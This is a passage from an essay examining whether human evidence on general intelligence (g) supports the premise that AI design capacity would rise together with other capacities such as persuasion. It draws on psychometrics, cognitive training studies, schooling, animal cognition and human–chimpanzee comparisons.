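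Even a genetic correlation may not mean that any gene affects both traits. If people who are good with words tend to have children with people who are good with numbers, their children will tend to inherit both advantages. In 2022 Richard Border and colleagues showed that this kind of mating inflates estimates of genetic correlations for a wide range of traits. Some of the positive manifold might therefore depend on how people choose partners.

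All these explanations could be partly true. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues combine several in one model, in which abilities strengthen one another, some (such as working memory) affect many others, the environment amplifies early advantages, and every test measures several abilities at once. A table of correlations can't show how much each mechanism contributes. Finding that out will take experiments, studies of development and better measurements of the brain.

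### Four attacks on the reality of g

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the most famous attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused psychologists of reification, or mistaking a mathematical abstraction for a thing in the head. He noted that things can correlate without a common cause, as his own age did with the population of Mexico and the price of cheese. He also argued that we can rotate the factors from a battery of tests until none is general. *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (Thomson, 1951) had warned of the danger of "reifying" factors decades earlier.

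But rotation does not remove the correlations. The rotated factors usually correlate with one another, so g reappears as a higher-level factor. Louis Thurstone, the psychologist whose rotated factors Gould preferred, came to accept that a hierarchy with g at the top might be the best description. Gould's point about causes is still valid, but it is no reason to doubt that the abilities correlate.

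Shalizi argues that finding a large single factor is not evidence for g, because positively correlated tests would produce one whether or not g exists. He generated a thousand random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and a single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance on average, about as much as g does in real batteries. He also simulated a version of Thomson's theory with 11 tests, 2,766 independent abilities and 1,000 people. In one run, a single factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance and a standard statistical check gave no sign that a second was needed, but the average over a thousand repeats was 29 per cent. He concedes that the simulation fits a single factor too well, because real batteries need several, and that his argument does not disprove g.

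Shalizi also claims that the positive correlations themselves are partly a product of how psychologists choose tests. If they accept a new intelligence test only when it correlates with the old ones, a positive manifold is guaranteed. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* has a good reply to this, which is that g also appears in batteries whose designers did not believe in it. The authors of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery wanted to measure separate abilities and regarded g as a statistical artefact. All of its 29 tests still correlated positively, at between 0.05 and 0.73. Jean Piaget's tasks were meant to study stages of development that all children go through, not differences between children. When researchers gave 27 of them to 150 children, every task loaded on a general factor, at between 0.32 and 0.80. (These loadings are probably somewhat too high, because the sample included extra children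 with mild intellectual disabilities.)

The same essay argues that g can be real even if it has no single cause. Height is the sum of the lengths of many bones, but people really do differ in height. Stucchio's *P, a Statistical Myth* adds that Shalizi's reasoning would also make the pressure of a gas a myth. These are fair replies to anyone who thinks a quantity with many parts is not real, but they don't help us predict what happens in a system with different parts. For example, arm length and leg length correlate strongly across people, but an engineer can build a robot with long arms and short legs.

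The psychometrician Peter Schönemann objected that the tests do not determine what g is. In the four-test example, each person has four scores but five unknowns, g and the four specific parts. The best prediction of g from the scores captures 78.4 per cent of its variance and leaves the other 21.6 per cent undetermined. If we keep the predicted part and reverse the sign of the rest, we get a second version of g that fits the data just as well. The two versions correlate at only 0.784 − 0.216 = 0.568, so someone could be well above average on one and below average on the other.

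The problem shrinks as we add tests. If g were the only thing Johnson and colleagues' 42 tests had in common, any two versions of it would correlate at 0.92 or more. The group factors in real data lower this figure, but two versions of g can still differ much less with a large battery than with four tests. Schönemann's objection also concerns only the unobserved factor, so it doesn't affect the correlations between test scores.

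Howard Gardner, a developmental psychologist, rejected the idea of one general intelligence in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He proposed seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He relied less on test scores than on prodigies, on brain injuries that damage one ability and spare others, and on skills that different cultures value.

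In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of these intelligences and for an eighth that Gardner added later, understanding nature. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests loaded substantially on a general factor. The musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests had lower loadings. So several of Gardner's intelligences correlate with one another, although he was right that some valued abilities have little to do with g. The interpersonal result mildly supports the correlation premise, because persuasion depends partly on understanding people. But the tests asked people to reason about social situations, and someone who does this well may still be bad at persuasion.

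### What the explanations imply for the correlation premise

Any of the five explanations could make the target capacities rise with design capacity, so showing that g is not a single cause does not refute the correlation premise. Even if Thomson was right, people who do well on one mental test still tend to do well on others. A stronger objection would be that the correlations depend on the choice of tests. Such dependence is unlikely for ordinary mental tests, but it remains a concern for persuasion and wisdom, which standard batteries leave out.

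The reason human abilities correlate affects where else we should expect a correlation. The premise is most likely to hold if the abilities draw on a single resource, provided that design and the target capacities both depend on that resource and that systems become better designers by getting more of it. Shared schooling and choice of partners, as explanations, give the premise much less support, because they link abilities across people without linking them within any one mind.

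Krakauer applies the same distinction to language models. Their scores on different benchmarks might correlate because the models share a mechanism, such as their architecture or training objective. The correlations might also come from overlapping training data, or from newer models being better at everything. The table gives the corresponding condition for each explanation. In every case, the systems must also differ in whatever produces the correlation.

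| Explanation | What produces the correlation among people | What artificial systems would need for it to recur |
|---|---|---|
| Single resource | People differ in one resource that all tasks use, such as processing speed | One resource that limits both design and the target capacities |
| Sampling | Different tasks use many of the same small, independent elements | Components that design and the target capacities both use, with a large overlap |
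| Mutualism | Abilities help one another to grow during development | A learning process in which progress in design helps progress in the target capacities, or the reverse |
| Process overlap | Many tasks need the same few executive processes, and other strengths can't make up for weak ones | General processes that still limit performance on both kinds of task at high levels of ability |
| Common influences | Genes, health and schooling affect many separate abilities | Influences such as training data or computing power that improve many capacities in the same system |

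## When one ability is raised, do the others rise?

The correlation premise is about change, because in an intelligence explosion design capacity would grow with each generation of systems. The positive manifold describes differences between people, usually people tested at about the same time, so we can't infer from it what would happen to someone's other scores if we raised one of them.

### Differences between people and changes within them

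Suppose three engineers practise design and public speaking, and each weekly hour of practice gives one point of skill. Ann has 10 hours a week to practise, Ben has 20 and Cara has 30, and each splits the time equally between the two skills. They score 5, 10 and 15 in both, so the skills correlate perfectly across the three engineers.

Ann then moves two hours a week from speaking to design. Her design score rises to 7 and her speaking score falls to 3. If she had instead found four extra hours a week and divided them equally, both scores would have risen to 7. The effect on her speaking therefore depends on how she improves her design. The correlation arose because some people have more time than others, and we can't use it to predict which method Ann will choose.

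Even when abilities help one another, the correlation between people can exaggerate how much. In the mutualism simulation by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, the 16 abilities correlate at about 0.5, so a simulated person who is one point above average in one ability is about half a point above average in each of the others. But if we raise the limit on one person's first ability by 1, then by the solution in the previous section, that ability rises by 1.2/1.05 = 1.14 and each of the others by 0.2/1.05 = 0.19, only a sixth as much.

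In 2003 the psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that a factor that explains differences between people need not correspond to anything at work inside each of them. The psychologist Peter Molenaar used ergodicity, a concept from physics, to explain when the pattern of differences between people matches the pattern of changes within each person. They match only if everyone's abilities vary together over time in the same way and the averages and correlations stay constant. Learning breaks the second condition because it changes the averages.

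Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, measured the size of the mismatch. They paid 101 adults aged 20 to 31 to do nine tasks on about 100 days over roughly six months. The tasks covered perceptual speed, memory for lists and locations, and working memory. The researchers calculated a table of correlations for each participant, which showed whether that person tended to do better than usual on several tasks on the same day. They compared these tables with the ordinary kind, calculated across people from tests taken before the daily sessions began.

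The participants' correlation tables differed from one another and from the table across people, and g was much less prominent in them. One index of how evenly all nine tasks contribute to the largest factor has a maximum of 3. It was 2.93 across people but averaged 2.08 within individuals, and 1.06 after the researchers removed gradual trends such as improvement with practice. With the trends removed, the correlations across people predicted a person's day-to-day performance on almost every task no better than guessing that person's own average.

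Daily changes in performance are weak evidence about the large, lasting changes in the explosion argument. Schmiedek and colleagues suggest that people may change strategies from day to day or, when stressed, save their effort for the tasks they like. The participants also practised every task, so the stronger g found when trends are left in the data does not show that improving at one task helped with another. To test that, researchers have to raise one ability and measure the others.

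### Training working memory

If raising one ability ever raises others, raising working memory should, because it is so closely related to g. Before the daily sessions began, Schmiedek and colleagues estimated that working memory, as measured by their tasks, correlated with reasoning at 0.82 to 0.96 after correcting for measurement error.

In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined the results of 87 publications, which made 145 comparisons between people who trained their working memory and control groups. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises the results for control groups that did some other activity. The gain was about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks nearly identical to the trained ones and about 0.3 on other working memory tasks. The average gain was less than 0.1 on tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading comprehension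 and arithmetic.

If a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in working memory carried over to reasoning at the rate of 0.82 that the correlation between people suggests, reasoning would rise by about 0.25 standard deviations, or nearly 4 IQ points. The actual gain was less than 1.5 points.

Even the small gain may not be real. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 on adults' nonverbal ability. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports a randomised trial whose results favoured no effect. It also points out that the five largest results behind the 0.10 figure came from groups of fewer than 20 people. In four of those five, the control group's scores fell for no clear reason, and by more than the trained group's scores rose.

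*Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* reports an experiment on one pair of abilities. People with better working memory tend to be better at analogies, but training that improved the participants' working memory did not improve their analogical reasoning.

Far transfer is psychologists' term for improvement on tasks unlike the trained ones. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Gobet and colleagues (2019) combined the results of earlier meta-analyses to look for it. They started with 119 far-transfer effects of working memory training, then added programmes such as music, chess and video games, which brought the total to 233 effects. After they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect was zero. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024), a review of cognitive training in sport, still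 treats this finding as current.

Most of these programmes were short, often about 10 hours, and a longer one might do more. In 2010 Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger reported that the young adults who had practised for 100 days also improved slightly on broad measures of reasoning and memory. The comparison group had done no training, so expectation or familiarity with being tested may explain some of the gain.

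Long practice can also change what a test measures. After the 100 days, the correlation between the working memory tasks and reasoning had fallen to between 0.50 and 0.68, perhaps because people had learned tricks that worked only for those tasks. A high score reached through practice is a weaker sign of someone's other abilities than the same score on a first attempt.

### An extra year of school

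Schooling lasts much longer than any training programme and covers far more. People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, but more able pupils also tend to stay in education longer, so we cannot tell from the correlation alone how much schooling contributes. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from studies that tried to separate the two effects. The studies had more than 600,000 participants and made three kinds of comparison.

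| Comparison | Gain per year of education |
|---|---|
| People with the same childhood test score who spent different lengths of time in education | 1.2 IQ points |
| People affected and not affected by a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

The middle estimate is probably the best guide to lasting effects, although it applies mainly to people who would otherwise have left school early. In Norway, for example, districts added two years of compulsory schooling at different times, and the reform raised young men's scores by about 3.7 points per year of school. The highest estimate comes from children of around 10, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether those gains lasted into adulthood.

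The lowest estimate may still be too high. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) examines a weakness in the first comparison. Childhood tests contain error, so two people with the same score can differ in ability, and the more able one will tend to stay in education longer. When the researchers modelled this error, the estimated effect of higher education shrank.

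Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains in reasoning, memory and speed as well as in vocabulary and general knowledge. This looks more encouraging for the correlation premise than the training studies do. But schools teach many things, so pupils could make many separate gains without one causing another. In the studies of children near the cutoff date, the gain was 6.2 points on tests of school subjects and 3.8 points on other tests.

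Almost all of these studies analysed single tests, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not say whether schooling raises g itself. Ritchie, Bates and Deary had examined this question in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015), using data from 1,091 Scots born in 1936. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and they took ten tests at about 70. The researchers compared three statistical models, each allowing for the score at 11. In the first, education affected the later scores only through g. In the second, it affected g and also some tests directly. In the third, it affected only individual tests.

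The third model fitted best. Education was directly linked to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to memory for a story. The other three all measured working memory. If schooling had raised g, scores on those three should have risen too, because they correlated positively with all the others.

This is only one study, and all three models fitted the data well in absolute terms. Nearly 60 years separated school from the final tests, so a general benefit could have faded. The researchers also had only one test from childhood and could not measure how g had changed.

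The correlation premise depends less on whether schooling raises g than on whether it improves abilities that schools do not teach. The seven tests included matrix puzzles and copying patterns with blocks, which are not school subjects, so some benefit may have spread. But the effects were small and did not extend to some closely related abilities.

### Rising scores over the twentieth century

Average intelligence test scores rose by about three IQ points per decade during the twentieth century, according to *Inequality, Education, Workforce Preparedness, and Complex Problem Solving*. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. At that rate, the average score rises by one standard deviation in 50 years. Such a rapid rise must come mostly from environmental changes, such as longer schooling, better health and smaller families.

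If g had risen, scores on each test should have gone up in proportion to that test's g loading. A one-standard-deviation rise in g would add 0.8 standard deviations to scores on a test with a loading of 0.8, and 0.5 to scores on one with a loading of 0.5. But in a 2013 meta-analysis that Ritchie and colleagues cite, Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier found that scores tended to rise more on tests with lower g loadings.

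Scores can rise much more on one test than on another. In *What Is Intelligence?*, Flynn calculated that between 1947 and 2002 American children gained about 24 IQ points on a test that asks what two things have in common, but only about 2 on arithmetic, although both tests correlate strongly with g. Within each generation, children who were good at one test still tended to be good at the other.

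These results don't rule out a small rise in g alongside much larger gains in particular skills, such as sorting things into abstract categories. But they show that a population can improve greatly on one highly g-loaded test and hardly at all on another.

### Damage to the brain

Brain injuries lower abilities instead of raising them, and Jensen cited them as an objection to Thomson's sampling theory. In *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, Protzko and Colom (2021) used them to test several explanations of the positive manifold. They concluded that damage to a small area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, impairs particular abilities rather than all of them.

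Protzko and Colom think this counts against any model in which losing one ability should lower the others, including mutualism. In the simulation with 16 abilities, if all the limits are equal, the complete loss of one ability would eventually lower each of the others by a sixth. A defender of mutualism could reply that abilities may help one another grow in childhood without depending on one another in adulthood. Protzko and Colom think that some models with a general factor are consistent with the evidence, as is one version of Thomson's theory, despite Jensen's objection.

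Other researchers put more weight on deficits that occur together. *On the low dimensionality of behavioral deficits* (Corbetta, Siegel and Shulman, 2018) cites growing evidence that impairments after a stroke correlate across patients and fall into a small number of patterns. The location of the damage seems to explain part of the disagreement. Arbula and colleagues (2020) cite studies in which damage impaired several kinds of ability when it affected hubs, which link many other parts of the brain, or places where many nerve fibres converge, while damage at the edge of the network had narrower effects.

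Losing one ability can leave the others mostly intact, but damage to something many abilities share can impair several at once.

### Changing the brain instead of one skill

Someone who accepts the correlation premise can object that training one skill is the wrong comparison. A system that designs AI could change how its successor learns, not just train it on a few tasks, and a better learner should improve at many things. The closest human equivalents would be changes to brain size, health or genes. In the invented example, such a change would be like giving Ann more hours instead of moving the ones she has.

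This is a good objection to relying on the training studies. The evidence on hubs supports it to some extent, and so does research on ageing. In 2019 Elliot Tucker-Drob, Andreas Brandmaier and Lindenberger combined studies that had tested the same adults repeatedly. They found that about 60 per cent of the variation in how people's abilities changed was shared across abilities. Someone whose memory declines unusually fast therefore tends to decline faster in reasoning and speed as well. These changes occur within people, and they are much more general than those found in the training studies.

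But most of this evidence is about decline. Damage to something that every ability needs can lower all of them, while improving it will help only the abilities it was limiting. Similarly, a car with a broken fuel pump won't start, but a better pump may not make a working car any faster.

Genes come closer to the kind of change the objection describes, because they affect how the brain develops from the start. Many genetic variants affect several abilities, although de la Fuente and colleagues found that the overlap varies widely from test to test. Their results describe natural differences between people, so they don't show what would happen if someone deliberately changed many genes at once to improve one ability. A designer who selected only for that ability might favour the variants with the narrowest effects.

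The evidence on brain structure is even less direct. Brain size correlates only weakly with intelligence. *Brain resilience across the general cognitive ability distribution* (Santonja, Martínez and colleagues, 2021) compared the brain connections of 58 members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, with those of 129 people of average ability. The groups' scores on a test of matrix puzzles differed by the equivalent of 33 IQ points. The researchers used a computer to delete regions from a map of each person's brain network, starting with those that the most paths ran through. The Mensa members' networks were better connected at the start and held together better as regions were deleted.

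A more robust network might well help with many tasks. But Santonja and colleagues measured only one kind of reasoning, and they compared different people instead of changing anyone's brain. Nearly all the average participants' scans also came from a separate American project, although the scanning methods were almost identical.

The historical rise in test scores partly tests whether better conditions raise all abilities together. Children's health and nutrition improved greatly over the twentieth century, and if this had been the main cause of the rise, we might expect the gains to have been more even across abilities. But schooling and everyday life also changed, so larger changes in particular skills could have obscured a general benefit from better health.

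The objection also depends on what the designer tries to improve. A better general learning method could raise many capacities, but one that works especially well for programming might raise design capacity and little else. Human evidence is of little help here, because even the large gap in ability between Santonja and colleagues' two groups seemed to reflect how well their brain networks were connected, not a different kind of network.

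## Would the correlation hold in minds built differently from ours?

An AI system may be a different kind of network from a human brain, or not a network at all. The argument from g therefore needs a reason to expect a correlation found among people to hold in such a system.

### When a correlation carries over

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Among 40-year-olds, the correlation more or less disappears. Nobody could have predicted this from the children's measurements without also knowing that age was responsible.

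We can sometimes extend a correlation to new cases without knowing its cause. In 1853 the physicists Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz reported that metals which conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. Nobody yet knew about electrons, which carry both through a metal, but the pattern held in so many metals that it was reasonable to expect it in the next one. The same inference would have failed for diamond, which conducts heat about five times as well as copper but hardly conducts electricity, because vibrations of its atoms carry the heat.

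We can expect a correlation to hold in a new population if we know that the population shares the mechanism that produces it, or if the correlation has appeared in many populations with different mechanisms. Research on human intelligence meets neither condition, because psychologists disagree about the mechanism and everyone they have tested has had a human brain.

Learning whether AI systems share the mechanism raises another problem. Researchers have to study AI systems to find out, and if they study them closely enough, they can measure the correlation directly and no longer need the human data. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, he argues that scientists can escape it by comparing two populations only at the stages of the mechanism where they are likely to differ in ways that matter. This would help with future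 AI systems, which nobody can measure yet, but it requires knowing the mechanism's stages, and we don't know them for g.

### What an artificial mind would have to share

Each explanation of the positive manifold sets a condition for the correlation to recur, and AI developers could meet or avoid all of them.

Computing power is the obvious candidate for a single resource behind many abilities. A person uses one brain for everything, so a better brain can help with many tasks, but a developer can devote all of a machine's computing power to one task. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, and a faster Deep Blue would have been better only at chess. The sampling account has the same problem. Design and persuasion may use many of the same components in a system that learned both, but a developer could build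 a system that designs without the components needed only for persuasion.

Process overlap looks harder to reproduce. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, which limits them on many different tasks. A computer with enough memory for all of these tasks would not have this limit or the correlation it produces. Other limits might replace it, but we have no reason to think that they would connect the same abilities.

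Mutualism can have little effect in a system that trains only on programming, because the system has few other abilities for its programming skill to improve. People's choice of partners, one of the common influences, has no obvious counterpart in such a system.

Developers may well build systems that meet these conditions, since customers want systems that do many things. But the correlation would then come from the developers' choices, which we can't infer from g.

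### Comparisons between species

Animals are the nearest thing we have to a sample of differently built minds. Researchers have looked for general factors in animals both by comparing the averages of different species and by comparing individuals of the same species. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose three species average 10, 20 and 30 points on each of two tests. The averages correlate perfectly. But within each species, the animals that score 3 points above average on one test might all score 3 points below average on the other, and vice versa, which is a correlation of −1.

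Comparing species is in one way closer to the argument about AI than comparing members of one species, which mostly share a design. A new generation of AI systems can have a new design, much as a new species can have a different brain.

In 2006 Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson combined published experiments on 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species). There were nine kinds of experiment, such as reaching around a barrier or using a tool. Some genera generally did better than others, with the great apes at the top, and there was little sign that any genus was especially good at one kind of task. In a 2007 follow-up, Deaner and other colleagues found that a genus's absolute brain size predicted its overall performance better than brain size relative to the body did.

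In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) compared 62 primate species using published reports of behaviour instead of test results. They counted reports of innovation, learning from others, tool use, extracting hidden food and tactical deception, which means misleading another animal to gain something. Scientists have studied some species far more than others, and the analysis allowed for this. All five measures correlated positively across species, and one factor accounted for about 65 per cent of the variance.

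This is some of the best evidence for the correlation premise outside our own species. Tool use is distantly related to design, and deception to strategy and persuasion, so Reader and colleagues measured something like both G and H in the same species. They also concluded that high general intelligence had evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. The species therefore provide more independent evidence than they would if all the intelligent ones had inherited their abilities from a common ancestor.

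Measuring a species' ability is difficult, though. Gibbons once had a reputation for being bad at pulling in food with a string. In 1967 Benjamin Beck found that they did much better when he raised the strings off the floor, because gibbons have long, hooked fingers that make it hard to pick things up from a flat surface. If an apparatus suits one species' hands and not another's, the first species will do better on every task that uses it.

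A more basic problem is that natural selection works on many abilities at once. A monkey that finds hidden food but cannot cope with rivals will leave few offspring. This could make abilities correlate across species even if they had nothing in common inside the brain. An AI developer, by contrast, can reward a system for design alone.

All primates also have broadly similar brains, so a pattern found across them may not hold in minds built differently. Birds would extend the sample, since their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago and their forebrains have a different layout. *“Birdbrains” should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017) argues that reviewers have relied too heavily on mammals despite plenty of evidence from birds.

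### Comparisons within a species

In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed the evidence on whether individual animals also differ in general ability, and concluded that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with such differences. In 2003, in one of the first of these studies, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks and found that a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance. Similar results exist for some birds. In 2018 Benjamin Ashton and colleagues reported that wild Australian magpies that did well on one of four tasks tended to do well on the others.

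A general factor in animals might not reflect intelligence. Most tests use food as a reward, so a hungry or bold animal may do better on all of them. Burkart and colleagues recognise that the factor needs validating, especially in primates, and propose tests to do so.

The results for chimpanzees, our closest relatives, conflict. An earlier study had found a heritable g among individual chimpanzees, and Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and Hopkins (2015), in *The more g-loaded, the more heritable, evolvable, and phenotypically variable*, reported that tests with higher g loadings were also more heritable. But Herrmann and colleagues (2010) gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, and found that two factors, rather than one, best described the chimpanzees' scores, one for spatial tasks and one for everything else. Three factors best described the children's scores, one each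 for spatial, physical and social tasks.

If Herrmann and colleagues are right, even our nearest relatives differ from us in which abilities correlate. In the two-year-old children they studied, dealing with objects and dealing with people formed separate factors. Design seems to draw on the first and persuasion on the second, though results from two-year-olds are limited evidence about adults.

The broadest survey, published by Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues in 2020, collected 555 correlations between cognitive measures within animal species. The average correlation was weak, at 0.185, with a margin of error from about 0.09 to 0.29. Two measures that correlate at 0.185 share about 3 per cent of their variance. The corresponding averages among people are above 0.5.

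Part of the gap probably comes from poor measurement, because animal tests often consist of a few trials on one day. If two tests each had a reliability of 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.185 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.46. Still, the evidence does not show that every species with a brain has a positive manifold as strong as the human one.

More than two dozen commentaries accompanied the review by Burkart and colleagues. In one, *General intelligence is a source of individual differences between species*, Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and colleagues (2017) describe a paradox in the review. General factors appear within several species and also between species, but the evidence becomes ambiguous when researchers give the same battery of tests to individuals of different species and analyse all the results together. They think the paradox can be resolved and that g is a source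 of differences between species. In another, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, Arden and Zietsch (2017) have doubts about ranking species by cognitive ability at all.

Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, and that we can't infer from it how a mind works or how it evolved. This objection only slightly weakens the claim that animals' abilities correlate, but it weakens predictions about AI more, because they depend on a view of how AI minds work.

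The review's account also allows for exceptions. Burkart and colleagues distinguish specialised skills that develop automatically, with fixed content, from skills that an animal learns and then performs automatically. General ability can explain the learned skills, but an otherwise unremarkable animal can excel at a skill that develops automatically. They expect the mix of the two kinds to vary widely among species. The mix could vary even more among AI systems.

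### Humans and chimpanzees

A LessWrong wiki article on general intelligence argues that g is the wrong evidence to use for this question. The unsigned article originated on Arbital, a discontinued website whose most prolific writers included the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

In the article's analogy, someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay in the air at all. This is much more useful than measuring the speed and turning radius of many pigeons to find which have the highest "Fly-Q". Likewise, we should ask what separates humans from chimpanzees. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but humans learned to build both, along with skyscrapers and spacecraft, without an instinct for any of them. Humans can also land probes on Mars and prove Fermat's Last Theorem, while chimpanzees can do neither.

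The proposed explanation is that very different tasks involve similar mental work. A ship's captain and a smith both plan in steps and correct their movements as they go, though an ancient Greek who knew nothing about the brain might have thought they had no skills in common. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates how one kind of learning can help with many tasks. Alice memorises the routes she needs in a new town, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid traffic and even plan the streets of another town.

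This argument avoids several problems with g because it compares humans with chimpanzees, which differ much more than any two people do and whose brains evolved somewhat differently. But it compares only two species. Any two points lie on a straight line, so if humans and chimpanzees differ on two abilities, the correlation between those abilities across the two species is exactly 1 or −1, however the abilities are connected.

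A defender can answer that humans are ahead on many abilities. If ten abilities were unrelated and each was equally likely to favour either species, the chance that one species would lead on all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. So one or more causes probably improved many human abilities together. However, the calculation overstates the evidence because the abilities are not a random sample. We notice what humans do well, and many of these abilities, including spaceflight and number theory, depend on the same writing and mathematics.

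Culture could explain much of the difference between humans and other apes. Humans 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but could not have landed a probe on Mars, and neither could anyone today who had to start from nothing. In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues compared two-year-old children, who have had little schooling, with adult and young apes. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children were right about three-quarters of the time and the apes about a third. A species that learns well from others can accumulate knowledge in every field, even if its members are not much better at working things out alone.

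Burkart and colleagues also favour a cultural account of how general intelligence evolves, in which young animals build their skills with a lot of social input. The magpie results give this some support, since magpies in larger groups did better on the tasks.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because a chimpanzee raised among people does not learn advanced mathematics. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her with their baby son for nine months. She learned some household tasks before he did, but she never learned to speak. Human and chimpanzee brains must also differ in some relevant way. The difference might be a better general ability to learn, or something narrower, such as language, that gives humans access to what other people know.

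The two possibilities have different implications for AI. A better general ability to learn should keep improving many capacities as it grows. Access to other people's knowledge could give a system many capacities at once, perhaps very quickly, but only up to the level people have already reached. To go further in science or strategy, the system would have to find things out for itself, and it might be much better at this in some fields than in others.

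The article also claims that we tend to underestimate how much tasks have in common, because we notice how they look and not the mental work they require. This may be true of sailing and metalwork, but psychologists who expected working memory training to improve reasoning overestimated how much the two have in common.

The article does not claim that every capacity comes with every other. A system that can drive blue cars can almost certainly drive red ones, while a system that plays perfect noughts and crosses need not be able to do anything else. Most interesting pairs of capacities fall between these extremes, and the article leaves open whether they go together. It considers it plausible that an AI could, at a given moment, be a superhumanly good engineer without being very good at modelling human psychology. If H is persuasion, such an AI would have a large G and a small H.

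### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they see no principled way to count or weigh the many possible goals and environments. One reasonable formula might give a system an overall intelligence of 3.56, while another might give a very different number. They conclude that intelligence has an enormous number of dimensions and that any single scale is arbitrary.

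They call a mind familiar to the extent that it thinks or behaves like ours, and strange to the extent that it doesn't. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, but octopuses at least have bodies and look for food and mates. An AI system needs none of these, runs on different material and gets its goals from its makers. They therefore expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with surprising failures, building on a similar view from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls such uneven systems "savants".

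Researchers can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier gives it a completely different label. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers make these mistakes because they respond consistently to real features of the data that people can't see. A classifier usually gives the same answers as a person, but it reaches them differently, so it makes different mistakes.

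The same reasoning applies to IQ tests. Language models already score above the human average on some of them, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this makes the models generally intelligent. They think that, at best, the puzzle-solving that IQ tests require correlates with another type of cognitive capacity "in one species". They are right that we have to establish what a score indicates separately for each new kind of mind. A person who does well on matrix puzzles will probably also do well at arithmetic, but our evidence for this comes from testing people and may not apply to other kinds of minds.

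Other parts of their case are less convincing. They say that different intellectual skills correlate poorly between animal species, which is hard to reconcile with the primate studies. They also rely on Gardner, although several of the intelligences he proposed as separate turned out to correlate.

More importantly, the correlation premise doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Reducing a person's size to one number requires choosing how much height counts relative to girth, but taller people still tend to be heavier. Their argument weakens Good's version of the intelligence explosion, which compares machines by overall intelligence. It weakens Chalmers's version much less, because he replaced overall intelligence with G and H.

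A system with uneven capacities can still satisfy strict tracking. Suppose an AI has a design capacity of 50 and a persuasion capacity of 2, on scales where the average person has 10 of each. If each new generation doubles both numbers, then after three generations persuasion will be 16, above the human average, and design will be 400. Unevenness at one moment is therefore weak evidence about whether capacities rise together, although it may mean that one of them is still far below the human level.

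### Restricting the premise to one type of system

Chalmers offered two ways to weaken the correlation premise, and both seem meant to allow for minds unlike ours. Someone who restricts the premise to one self-perpetuating type of system can still agree that AI systems in general are strange. The ability to design and the ability to persuade could be uncorrelated in millions of possible systems, and the restricted premise would need only one in which they are correlated.

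It is very easy to find a type of system in which the correlation holds. One such type consists of all systems whose target capacity, H, is at least as high as their design capacity, G, on some pair of scales. If G is above any level y in one of these systems, H is too. G therefore loosely tracks H within the type by definition, provided that the type has members at every level of G.

But this only turns the correlation obstacle into a failure of self-amplification. Each system must now be able to create a better designer of the same type, which means one whose target capacity has kept up. If the best designers it can build all have poor judgement, the chain stops or continues with systems of another type. To make progress, we need a type that we can describe without mentioning H, such as a particular architecture or way of learning, and evidence that H rises with G within that type.

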